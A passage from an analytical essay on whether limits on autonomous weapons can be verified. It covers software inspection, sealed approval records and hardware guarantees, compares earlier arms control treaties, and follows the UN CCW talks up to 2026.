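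In a flight test, inspectors could watch the drone find a truck and wait for approval, then jam its radio. They would catch a violation if it attacked anyway, but if it turned back, they would know only how it behaved that day. Its software could contain a different rule for a certain date or place, or for when it receives a secret code.

Investigators can study battlefield wreckage without the owner's permission. An intact memory chip might hold the software and even a record of the last flight. But many attack drones destroy themselves, and an army can encrypt the data on any chip that survives. Finding an autonomous mode would show only that the drone could attack without human control, not that it had done so.

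An army could install different software on a drone the day after it passed every test. At five minutes per drone, a hundred technicians could update 10,000 drones in little more than eight hours. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check it on their next visit, but the army could reinstall the approved version before they arrived. A software change alone would not be suspicious, because armies at war keep updating their drones to overcome new jamming. The violation could therefore go undetected until the drones attacked in large numbers, when it might be too late to respond.

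Even with complete access to a drone's software, inspectors can learn little about what the drone will run next week. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can always prove it is keeping an agreement by giving inspectors enough access. That is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but less so for software that can be replaced within days.

A treaty could instead ban any drone that has an autonomous mode, whether or not the mode is switched on. Inspectors would have to prove that no such mode was hidden in the software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider that virtually impossible, but they argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add that facility inspections and ordinary intelligence work should reveal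 any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat.

This argument is more convincing for a swarm whose members have to coordinate an attack than for the two drones here. An army could openly test how well the two drones find and hit trucks while a person approved each strike. It would only have to hide the final step of removing the person.

### Sealed records of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks after they happen instead of trying to prove in advance what a drone will do. Their proposed treaty would require a person to approve every attack, and an international body would audit the records.

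When an operator approves a strike, the control station saves the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. A device called a glass box, because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. A second glass box on the drone receives the hash and separately records when the weapon fires.

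Inspectors would regularly collect hashes of the army's records, while the army kept the records themselves. To check an attack later, the international body would ask the army for the record, and inspectors would recalculate its hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the attack, and the recorded times of the command and the shot would show whether the command came first. Altmann suggests waiting some months before the check, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps the enemy. Drones that destroy themselves would send their data to the control station before impact.

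The scheme reveals very little during the war, which removes much of the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, states accept monitoring more easily when they can be sure what a tool collects, but the monitoring side may have to reveal how the tool works to prove this. Glass boxes avoid this problem because both sides know the design and an enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful.

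Auditors could check a random sample of attacks instead of every one. If 1% of recorded attacks lacked proper approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such attack about 95% of the time. But this works only for attacks that the army records. A drone without a glass box would leave no hash, and the auditors might never learn that it had flown. Altmann suggests looking for indirect signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control. These signs could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because an army may have more operators than its rival thinks.

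A hash also cannot prove that a record was true when the computer sealed it. An army could feed the control station staged video, or let software issue commands under an officer's code. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Proving that the person thought about it is harder still. An operator who approves a target every 12 seconds would leave perfect records while exercising hardly any judgement.

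A rival also can't tell from a clean record what an army is saving for a larger war. The army could have people approve every strike in a border skirmish and still keep an autonomous mode ready for an invasion. Altmann says the scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of ways to cheat.

The draft UN text of July 2026 would require human judgement and control, and weapons whose workings are traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports these requirements. The draft would give armies a reason to keep better records, and traceable weapons would be easier to audit, but a rival would still need some right to see the records.

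### Special chips and mathematical proofs

Another idea is to build the check into the drone's computer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can report how the chip is being used or block forbidden uses. States might use these chips to show each other that their drones require human approval.

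If the processor only reports, an army can stop the reports and break its promise at any moment. Its rival would notice that the reports had stopped, and the agreement might survive if both sides wanted to keep reporting and could respond in kind. A processor that blocks forbidden uses would give a stronger guarantee, but Aarne and Petrie call this use in weapons quite speculative. Engineers would have to translate the treaty's terms into rules a chip can check, and prevent an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. The rival would have to confirm both without learning too much about the drone. Chips in civilian drones are no easier to control, because a chip can hardly detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

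Factories could also produce compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished chips. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10%. Aarne and Petrie designed the test mainly for data centres, where many kinds of cheating require a lot of chips, but 100 unrestricted drones could be enough for a surprise attack on an airfield.

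Cryptography may eventually let an army prove which software it ran without revealing the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which one such proof took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters. The recognition software on a small drone is much simpler, and an army could calculate the proofs after a battle, so speed may not be the main obstacle. The proof would show that a certain program had produced a certain result from a certain image, but not that the image came from the drone's camera, that no other program was running, or that a person approved the strike.

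### Limits that can be seen from outside

Governments could avoid many of these problems by setting limits on features that outsiders can see. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up soon. He suggests that states at least exchange photographs and measurements of their remotely controlled weapons and let inspectors visit bases and observe exercises.

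A limit on the number of drones would make cheating less rewarding, although it would not show which drones were autonomous. In the earlier example, if a cap reduced the value of a successful breach to the cheater from 8 to 7, the watching state would need to detect only 24% of failed attempts instead of 36%. Some bans work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures, probably in part because such lasers offer little advantage.

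Aarne and Petrie think rivals wouldn't need special chips to check a promise not to build huge drone fleets, though they worry that a state could quickly convert a large civilian fleet to military use. Large drones that need runways and hangars are the easiest to count, and the small quadcopters that armies use by the million are the hardest.

Limits on size and range have a similar weakness. Engineers can use a drone's fuel, engine and wings to estimate how far it can fly, and a software update can't turn a short-range quadcopter into a bomber. But a limit on large drones doesn't cover small ones. Vaynman and Volpe note that the main export limits, based on a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, covered only 7% of drone systems in 2012.

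Limits on targets would deal more directly with the dangers of autonomy. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A separate ICRC paper (2026) proposes limits on where, for how long and on what scale armies use these weapons. Outsiders can often see where a strike took place and what it hit, but if a drone destroys a tank and kills a soldier beside it, they can't tell from the damage which one it was aimed at.

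Inspectors could check some limits on what a weapon can target before a war. For example, a drone like the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, cannot target people if it has no sensor that can detect them. But a software update can switch a drone with a camera from attacking tanks to attacking people.

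## What did earlier arms control agreements achieve, and what ended them?

Rival states have sometimes accepted limits they could verify only in part or not at all. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some agreements restrained their members for decades, while others collapsed within weeks of a war starting.

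### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, four years before the first powered aeroplane flight, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and nobody knew how useful they would be. According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), governments also feared that aircraft would fly over the front and bomb undefended cities. The agreement set up no inspections, but it hardly needed them because any bombing would be obvious.

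The 1899 ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons expired in September 1905. By the second Hague conference in 1907, aircraft had improved and the great powers had become more hesitant about a ban. A committee voted 30 to 5 for renewal, with nine abstentions, according to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August on Papers Past. France and Russia voted against, and Germany would agree only if everyone else did. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the second ban, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Britain is not on the list of parties to the first ban in Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

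In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth present this as defiance of the Hague bans, but the first ban had lapsed and Germany had never joined the second. A separate 1907 rule forbade the bombing of undefended towns, but Liège was fortified.

Governments accepted the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons while aircraft were of little use, and most of the great powers dropped it once aircraft looked promising. Its time limit probably helped persuade them to sign and certainly made it easier to leave. Armies at war already depend on drones that guide themselves to a target, so these drones are past the stage that balloons had reached then. Governments might still agree to a similar ban on autonomous weapons that nobody has found a use for, but it could easily end once those weapons became useful.

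### Battleships and submarines

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in the world's five largest navies. For every five tons allowed to Britain and to the United States, Japan was allowed three, and France and Italy less than two each. The five governments wanted to avoid an expensive race that would leave them all roughly where they started. They relied on their own observers to count ships under construction. In 1930, after a failed attempt three years earlier, they extended the limits to smaller warships and submarines.

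The limits lasted 14 years. Japan had long resented its share, and it walked out of the renewal talks that began in 1935 and let the treaties expire. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes the ratio as imposed on Japan by Britain and the United States, and adds that both Japan and Germany cheated on their naval commitments. Observers could count ships, but they could not learn everything about a ship that way. In 1936, three years before the Second World War began, Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits, with a clause that let them build more if Japan refused to sign.

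A treaty that sets each country's share also sets a ranking, and a rising power may not accept its place for long. Governments that tried to cap drone fleets would have to agree on a ranking too. They would also have less time to react to a breach, since a drone factory can build thousands of aircraft in a month.

Governments tried to regulate how navies used submarines as well as how many vessels they had. Under the old law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after giving a warning and getting the crew to safety. German submarines mostly obeyed this rule at the start of the First World War. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to sink, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on submarines that seemed hostile. Germany began to attack without warning, and in May 1915 one of its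 submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people.

Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at the Washington talks. France and others refused, arguing that the fault lay in how Germany had used submarines. The powers instead reaffirmed the old rule in 1930 and again in 1936, without solving the problem that had made it fail.

On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and they could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Violations were easy to detect because survivors could describe them, but the rule still failed because following it put submarine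 crews in such danger.

A rule that a person must approve every drone strike could fail in the same way. If jamming cuts the link and the drone has to turn back, the army loses the chance to attack, much as the submarine lost its surprise. The comparison is weaker where the operator can keep control through a fibre-optic cable or choose a fixed target before launch, because the army can then obey the rule and still fight.

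### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Disease is slow and hard to aim, so generals wanted it much less than they wanted nuclear weapons. The treaty also extended a taboo against poison that is more than 2,000 years old. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

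The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was building a new and much larger biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. Western governments suspected this but lacked firm proof until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, 17 years after the signing. In the model of repeated play, few agreements could survive if cheating took that long to detect.

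This treaty survived. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the most successful bans, which is fair if success is measured by how rarely anyone has used such weapons. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country the United States worried about most. The treaty probably lasted because the other members did not want the weapons enough to start making them again when they learned that the Soviet Union was cheating.

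Limits on autonomy would be about as hard to verify as limits on biotechnology, because the forbidden part is software inside an ordinary machine. But armies want autonomy far more than they wanted anthrax, so they would be much less likely to keep complying if they learned that a rival had hidden an autonomous mode in its drones for 17 years.

### The American and Soviet missile treaties

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a series of limits on nuclear missiles and on defences against them. They limited defences because a country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and because its rival would build more missiles so that some got through.

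| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then national means | The United States left in 2019, after Russian violations |
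| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 | It expired on 5 February 2026 |

These treaties restrained weapons that both sides valued highly. Under the INF Treaty alone, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Only two governments had to agree, and each knew a nuclear war would destroy it.

Third countries contributed to the end of all three treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against North Korea and Iran. Russia's testing of forbidden missiles was the immediate cause of the INF Treaty's end. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of cheating, and five years of dispute did not bring it back into compliance. But Russian officials had complained as early as 2007 that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and American strategists had the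 same worry.

New START's inspections ended long before its limits did. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russian President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. Large missiles and bombers are visible from space, which may be why the limits could outlast the inspections for a while.

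Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that President Trump ignored the offer and insisted that a new treaty include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China replied that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, should cut theirs first. Russia wanted any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

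Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* describes the meeting as the first discussion of nuclear arms control between leaders since New START expired. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to cut weapons. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years later, but they did not need a third country to sign.

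### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the CCW, the UN weapons convention, banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them. The ban has no inspections, but as far as anyone knows, no army has broken it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to its narrow scope. Armies gave up very little, because their soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

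The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is also narrow, but armies would have to give up more to comply with it. In Ukraine, soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones, and a drone with a human operator is a poor substitute for an autonomous one when the enemy is jamming the signal.

The landmine treaty came about because milder rules had failed. A 1980 CCW protocol required armies to mark their minefields and keep them away from civilians. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaign groups pressed for a complete ban, but the CCW works by consensus, and only 14 countries called for a ban there. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel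 mines. The treaty still allows mines that only a vehicle will set off.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report on their own stockpiles, without routine inspections. They have destroyed more than 53 million mines. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their policies. In 2014 the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside Korea, though it never joined the treaty. Russia and China never joined either.

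After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its absence from the treaty mattered much more to its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty at the end of 2025. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*), and Poland's on 20 February. Poland had finished destroying its stockpile only ten years earlier. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, argued that Russia had aggressive intentions and had never accepted the ban itself, and said Poland would keep its new mines in storage unless a Russian attack became a realistic threat (The Independent, *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*). Finland plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*).

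Some of the evidence for leaving the Ottawa Convention was doubtful. A senior Polish member of parliament, quoted in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, said that Ukraine had slowed Russia's invasion with almost three million antipersonnel mines. Yet Scharre and Lamberth cite a June 2022 Human Rights Watch report that found no credible information that Ukrainian forces had used such mines in violation of the treaty. If anti-tank mines were mainly responsible for slowing the invasion, Poland could have laid those without leaving the treaty.

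Ukraine is still a member because the Ottawa Treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal during a war. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this. It also reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain that rise, since the first took effect only in the last days of the year.

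The treaty shows that a ban can change which weapons many armies own even if the strongest military powers don't join. All five countries that left border Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position, and they would probably be the first to refuse it or leave.

### Why did some limits last longer than others?

Scharre and Lamberth explain such outcomes with two groups of conditions. First, governments have to want a limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Second, the limit has to be workable. There must be a clear line between what it allows and what it bans, armies must be able to obey it in practice, and each side must be able to see whether the others are obeying. It also helps if few countries have to agree. The table applies the main conditions to the seven cases, and its ratings are rough judgements.

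| Limit | Military value | Clear line | Violations visible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Low, then rising | Yes | Yes | Lapsed after five years |
| Warships | High | Yes | Mostly | Lasted 14 years |
| Submarine rules | High | No | Yes | Collapsed in war |
| Biological weapons | Low | Yes | No | In force, despite a huge violation |
| American and Soviet missiles | High | Yes | Mostly | Lasted up to 32 years |
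| Blinding lasers | Limited | Yes | Yes, if used | In force |
| Antipersonnel mines | Low for most members, then rising for some | Yes | Partly | In force, with five withdrawals |

Whether limits on a weapon lasted corresponds most closely to its military value. No limit on a highly valued weapon still restrains the powers that agreed to it, and two of the other limits weakened when the weapons began to look more useful. Ease of checking compliance corresponds less closely, because states broke limits both when violations were easy to see, as with the submarine rules, and when they were hard to see, as in Soviet laboratories.

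Arms control could look more effective than it is, because the surviving bans may mostly cover weapons that few generals wanted. Governments choose which weapons to negotiate about, and they are most willing to give up the ones they need least. If an army would never have bought a blinding laser anyway, its compliance is little evidence that the treaty worked.

The missile treaties are the best evidence against this view, since both superpowers destroyed weapons they had spent heavily to build. Poison gas is also at least a partial exception. Britain and Germany each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the other's troops or cities.

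Britain and Germany also tried at first to spare each other's cities from bombing, but failed. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban on gas held because it was clearer. "No gas" leaves nothing to interpret, but a rule to bomb only military targets was hard to follow when factories stood among houses and most bombs missed. Unlike the ban on gas, the rule on bombing could also be broken by a navigation error. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered mass raids on London.

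Fear of retaliation was probably at least as important as the clear line. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. Both sides in Europe also knew from the previous war that gas was unlikely to decide a battle. Because all three factors were present in Europe, we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

The night of 24 August suggests that limits on targets could also fail for autonomous weapons. If two armies had agreed to send autonomous drones only against military vehicles, and one drone hit a bus, the other side would have to decide whether the strike was a mistake or meant the agreement was over. A complete ban would avoid that question, but Scharre and Lamberth concede that "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI.

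They also judge military value in hindsight, which makes their explanation harder to test. For example, they believe blinding lasers would be useful in battle, while Gubrud and Altmann think they offer little advantage. If the ban on blinding lasers had failed, someone could have cited the lasers as proof that useful weapons can't be banned.

### Upheaval at home

Vaynman attributes the timing of agreements between rivals to political upheaval, such as a new leader or a scandal, that makes a government less sure how its rival will behave. A weapon's usefulness changes too slowly to explain why rivals sign in one year and not another.

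The effect of new doubt about a rival depends on what the government believed before. If it was nearly certain its rival would cheat, doubt gives it a reason to risk an agreement, as long as inspections are thorough. If it was nearly certain its rival would cooperate, the two may have managed with an informal understanding, and doubt gives them a reason to write it down and add some light monitoring.

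An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose having no agreement is worth 0 to a government, and an agreement that its rival keeps is worth 3. If the rival cheats, the government loses 4 without inspections but only 1 with them, because it finds out sooner. Inspections subtract another 0.5 whether or not the rival cheats, partly because they reveal military secrets.

| Chance that the rival keeps the agreement | Average result without inspections | Average result with inspections |
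|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| 40% | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.3 |

If a government sees only a 10% chance that its rival will comply, it is better off with no agreement. At 40%, it still expects to be cheated more often than not, but an agreement with inspections is just worth having. If the chance falls from 95% to 70%, inspections that seemed unnecessary become worth paying for.

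Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and debated whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep to limits and how much inspection to demand. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including his falling popularity and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. The two leaders signed the treaty that December. It required far more intrusive inspections than the superpowers had accepted before.

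This story fits the theory, but it also fits others. Gorbachev badly needed to reduce military spending, and might have wanted the treaty even if each side had been sure of the other. Upheaval is also much more common than arms control, so it can at most create an opportunity for it. Upheaval may also destroy agreements. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, attributes the decline of nuclear arms control partly to domestic politics that punish compromise, along with new technologies and competition among several powers.

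If Vaynman is right, a limit on autonomous weapons could become possible at an unlikely moment, perhaps after a change of leader in Moscow or Beijing. Diplomats could make better use of that moment if engineers had already worked out how to inspect a drone.

### Treaties as a way to get ahead

Governments also negotiate to weaken their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: reducing weapons in general, removing those that make a first strike tempting, and gaining an advantage. Gaining an advantage may also help prevent war, if the agreement keeps a country weaker that is much more likely than others to start one. The article argues that successful treaties have often served several aims at once, and gives the ABM Treaty as its main example.

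In the talks that led to a 1971 treaty on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment there. This would have removed the American sensors that tracked submarines, so the United States agreed to ban only nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Governments can also protect their own weapons through a treaty's definitions. Before 94 countries signed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, Australia made sure that the definition excluded its own artillery shells, which each release two anti-tank munitions.

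Rivals in autonomous weapons would have similar reasons to bargain over definitions. A country with excellent software and few factories might propose a cap on the number of drones, while a country with many factories and weaker software might propose a ban on autonomy. Each would be asking the other to give up its main strength. A treaty that combined the cap and the ban might be fairer, but it would be harder to verify because inspectors would have to check compliance with both.

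Advantage explains Japan's departure from the naval treaty in 1936 better than the other theories do. Japan decided that it could do better without the treaty, although battleships had not become more horrible or harder to count.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The missile treaties show that bitter enemies can agree to limit weapons they care about, and that verification can improve with practice. The superpowers at first relied on satellites to check compliance, and took 15 years to accept inspectors on their bases. But the treaties had three advantages that most agreements on drones would lack.

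In the 1960s, many experts expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason the number stayed low. Another is that few countries can make the weapons, which need uranium or plutonium from large and expensive plants. Small drones, by contrast, need motors, batteries and chips that anyone can buy.

The more members a treaty has, the more likely it is that at least one will leave. If each member independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given decade, a treaty between two countries has an 81% chance of keeping both. The chance of keeping every member falls to 35% with ten members and about 1.5% with 40, roughly the number of countries that already have armed drones. A treaty can continue without some of its members, as the landmine treaty has after five departures. But when one member leaves, its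 neighbours become more likely to follow, so the real odds of keeping a group of rivals together could be better or worse than this calculation suggests.

Long-range missiles are also much easier to count than quadcopters, and a limit on the quadcopters' software would be even harder to check than a limit on their number.

Mutual vulnerability may be the most important difference between nuclear missiles and drones. If one side secretly added 100 warheads to its 1,550, the other could still destroy its cities in return, even if only a tenth of its own warheads survived a first strike. Small-scale cheating therefore gained very little, and the superpowers could tolerate imperfect checks. Drones have no similar threshold, and an army that secretly doubles its fleet from 10,000 to 20,000 may win a battle it would have lost. A drone agreement would therefore need better checks than the missile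 treaties had, although drones are harder to check.

Nuclear agreements such as the ABM Treaty are a closer precedent for limits on some large autonomous systems than for limits on quadcopters. A fleet of uncrewed vessels that could find and follow an enemy's missile submarines would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate, as missile defences did when the treaty was signed in 1972. Only a few navies could build such a fleet, and its larger vessels would be visible in port.

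Scharre and Lamberth prefer to compare military AI in general with the industrial weapons that appeared around 1900. Aircraft, submarines and poison gas came from technologies, such as engines and chemistry, that had too many civilian uses to ban, so governments tried to limit particular military uses instead. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, but many of the limits they agreed on did not last through the next war.

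## Why have more than ten years of UN talks not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty. Some of the states that have invested most in these weapons refuse to accept binding limits. In November 2026, more than 12 years after the talks began, the parties gave themselves another two years to write an agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding.

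### From first talks to a draft

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. An attempt to open treaty negotiations failed at the 2021 Review Conference, which meets every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the failure. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks in 2022.

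In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more definite task of agreeing on the elements of an "instrument". Diplomats use this word for any formal agreement, binding or not, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text and kept revising it as they argued. The group met formally for only ten days a year.

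Support for starting negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

The UN General Assembly also votes on the subject, usually first in its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament.

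| Vote | For | Against | What the resolution called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | A meeting in New York |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Finishing the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiating an agreement |

Support for the resolutions stayed almost constant as they became more demanding, but the opponents changed. India voted against in 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Human Rights Watch, *UN*, 2025). By October 2026, the United States and Israel had joined those three (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

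These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without intending to sign any resulting treaty. Few states oppose them, but those few include three of the countries whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, the last day of its last session. It reached consensus partly by leaving things out of the report. Several states listed the omissions the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

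| Subject | What the experts agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Armies need control and human judgement to comply with the law | A person must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Predictability | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects | Weapons must be reliable, predictable and traceable |
| Bans | The general rules of humanitarian law apply | Specific bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people |
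| Legal review | States review new weapons in line with their obligations | A new review after a weapon has changed |

Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium had already warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions. Losing traceability would also make the audits that Gubrud and Altmann propose harder to carry out.

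The report was still an achievement, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted a common definition of autonomous weapons after a decade of talks without one. But as Norway pointed out, states had yet to decide how much autonomy is acceptable.

Some states also interpret the agreed words differently. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It added that each "must" in the text only repeated duties that a state already had, according to another United Nations transcript.

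### Ban, regulate or leave the law alone?

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one to ban some autonomous weapons and another to restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) would ban those that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict.

Engineers might eventually overcome the practical objection to unpredictable weapons, but the objection to weapons that target people is partly moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the problem of an algorithm making life-and-death decisions. A government that cares only about accuracy could therefore support the ban on unpredictable weapons but reject the ban on weapons that target people.

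Russia argues that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye also opposes a binding agreement. India wants to avoid stigmatising a new technology and stresses that states face different security conditions.

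The American position is more flexible. The United States told the same meeting that it wanted several years of detailed work on how existing law applies to these weapons and what armies should do to comply. It has favoured putting the results into non-binding guidelines.

Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but general rules leave a lot to each army's judgement. Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in one attack out of 50. One army might consider that accurate enough for use near a town, another might not, and both could say they were obeying the law. A treaty could settle the matter by banning the use of such drones near towns. Austria similarly warned of a "myriad" of national interpretations.

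Some states support new rules while arming themselves. China and Ukraine expressed support for or openness to a new protocol at the Review Conference, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing *The Guardian*. In 2021 China had backed a ban only on using autonomous weapons, which would have left it free to develop and build them.

A government that prefers joint restraint may still have to match its rival, as Ukraine does in its war with Russia, so arming while supporting a treaty is not necessarily hypocritical. But a government risks little by supporting a treaty that Russia is likely to block, so a statement of support is weak evidence of what either country would sign.

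Press accounts disagree about whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. Antena 3 lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites an NPR report that they were among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. Both had joined a paper by 44 states on the future of the talks, published by the United Nations (2025). France told the September meeting that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work with others on one that everyone could accept. France may therefore have wanted negotiations without insisting on a binding result.

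### The Review Conference

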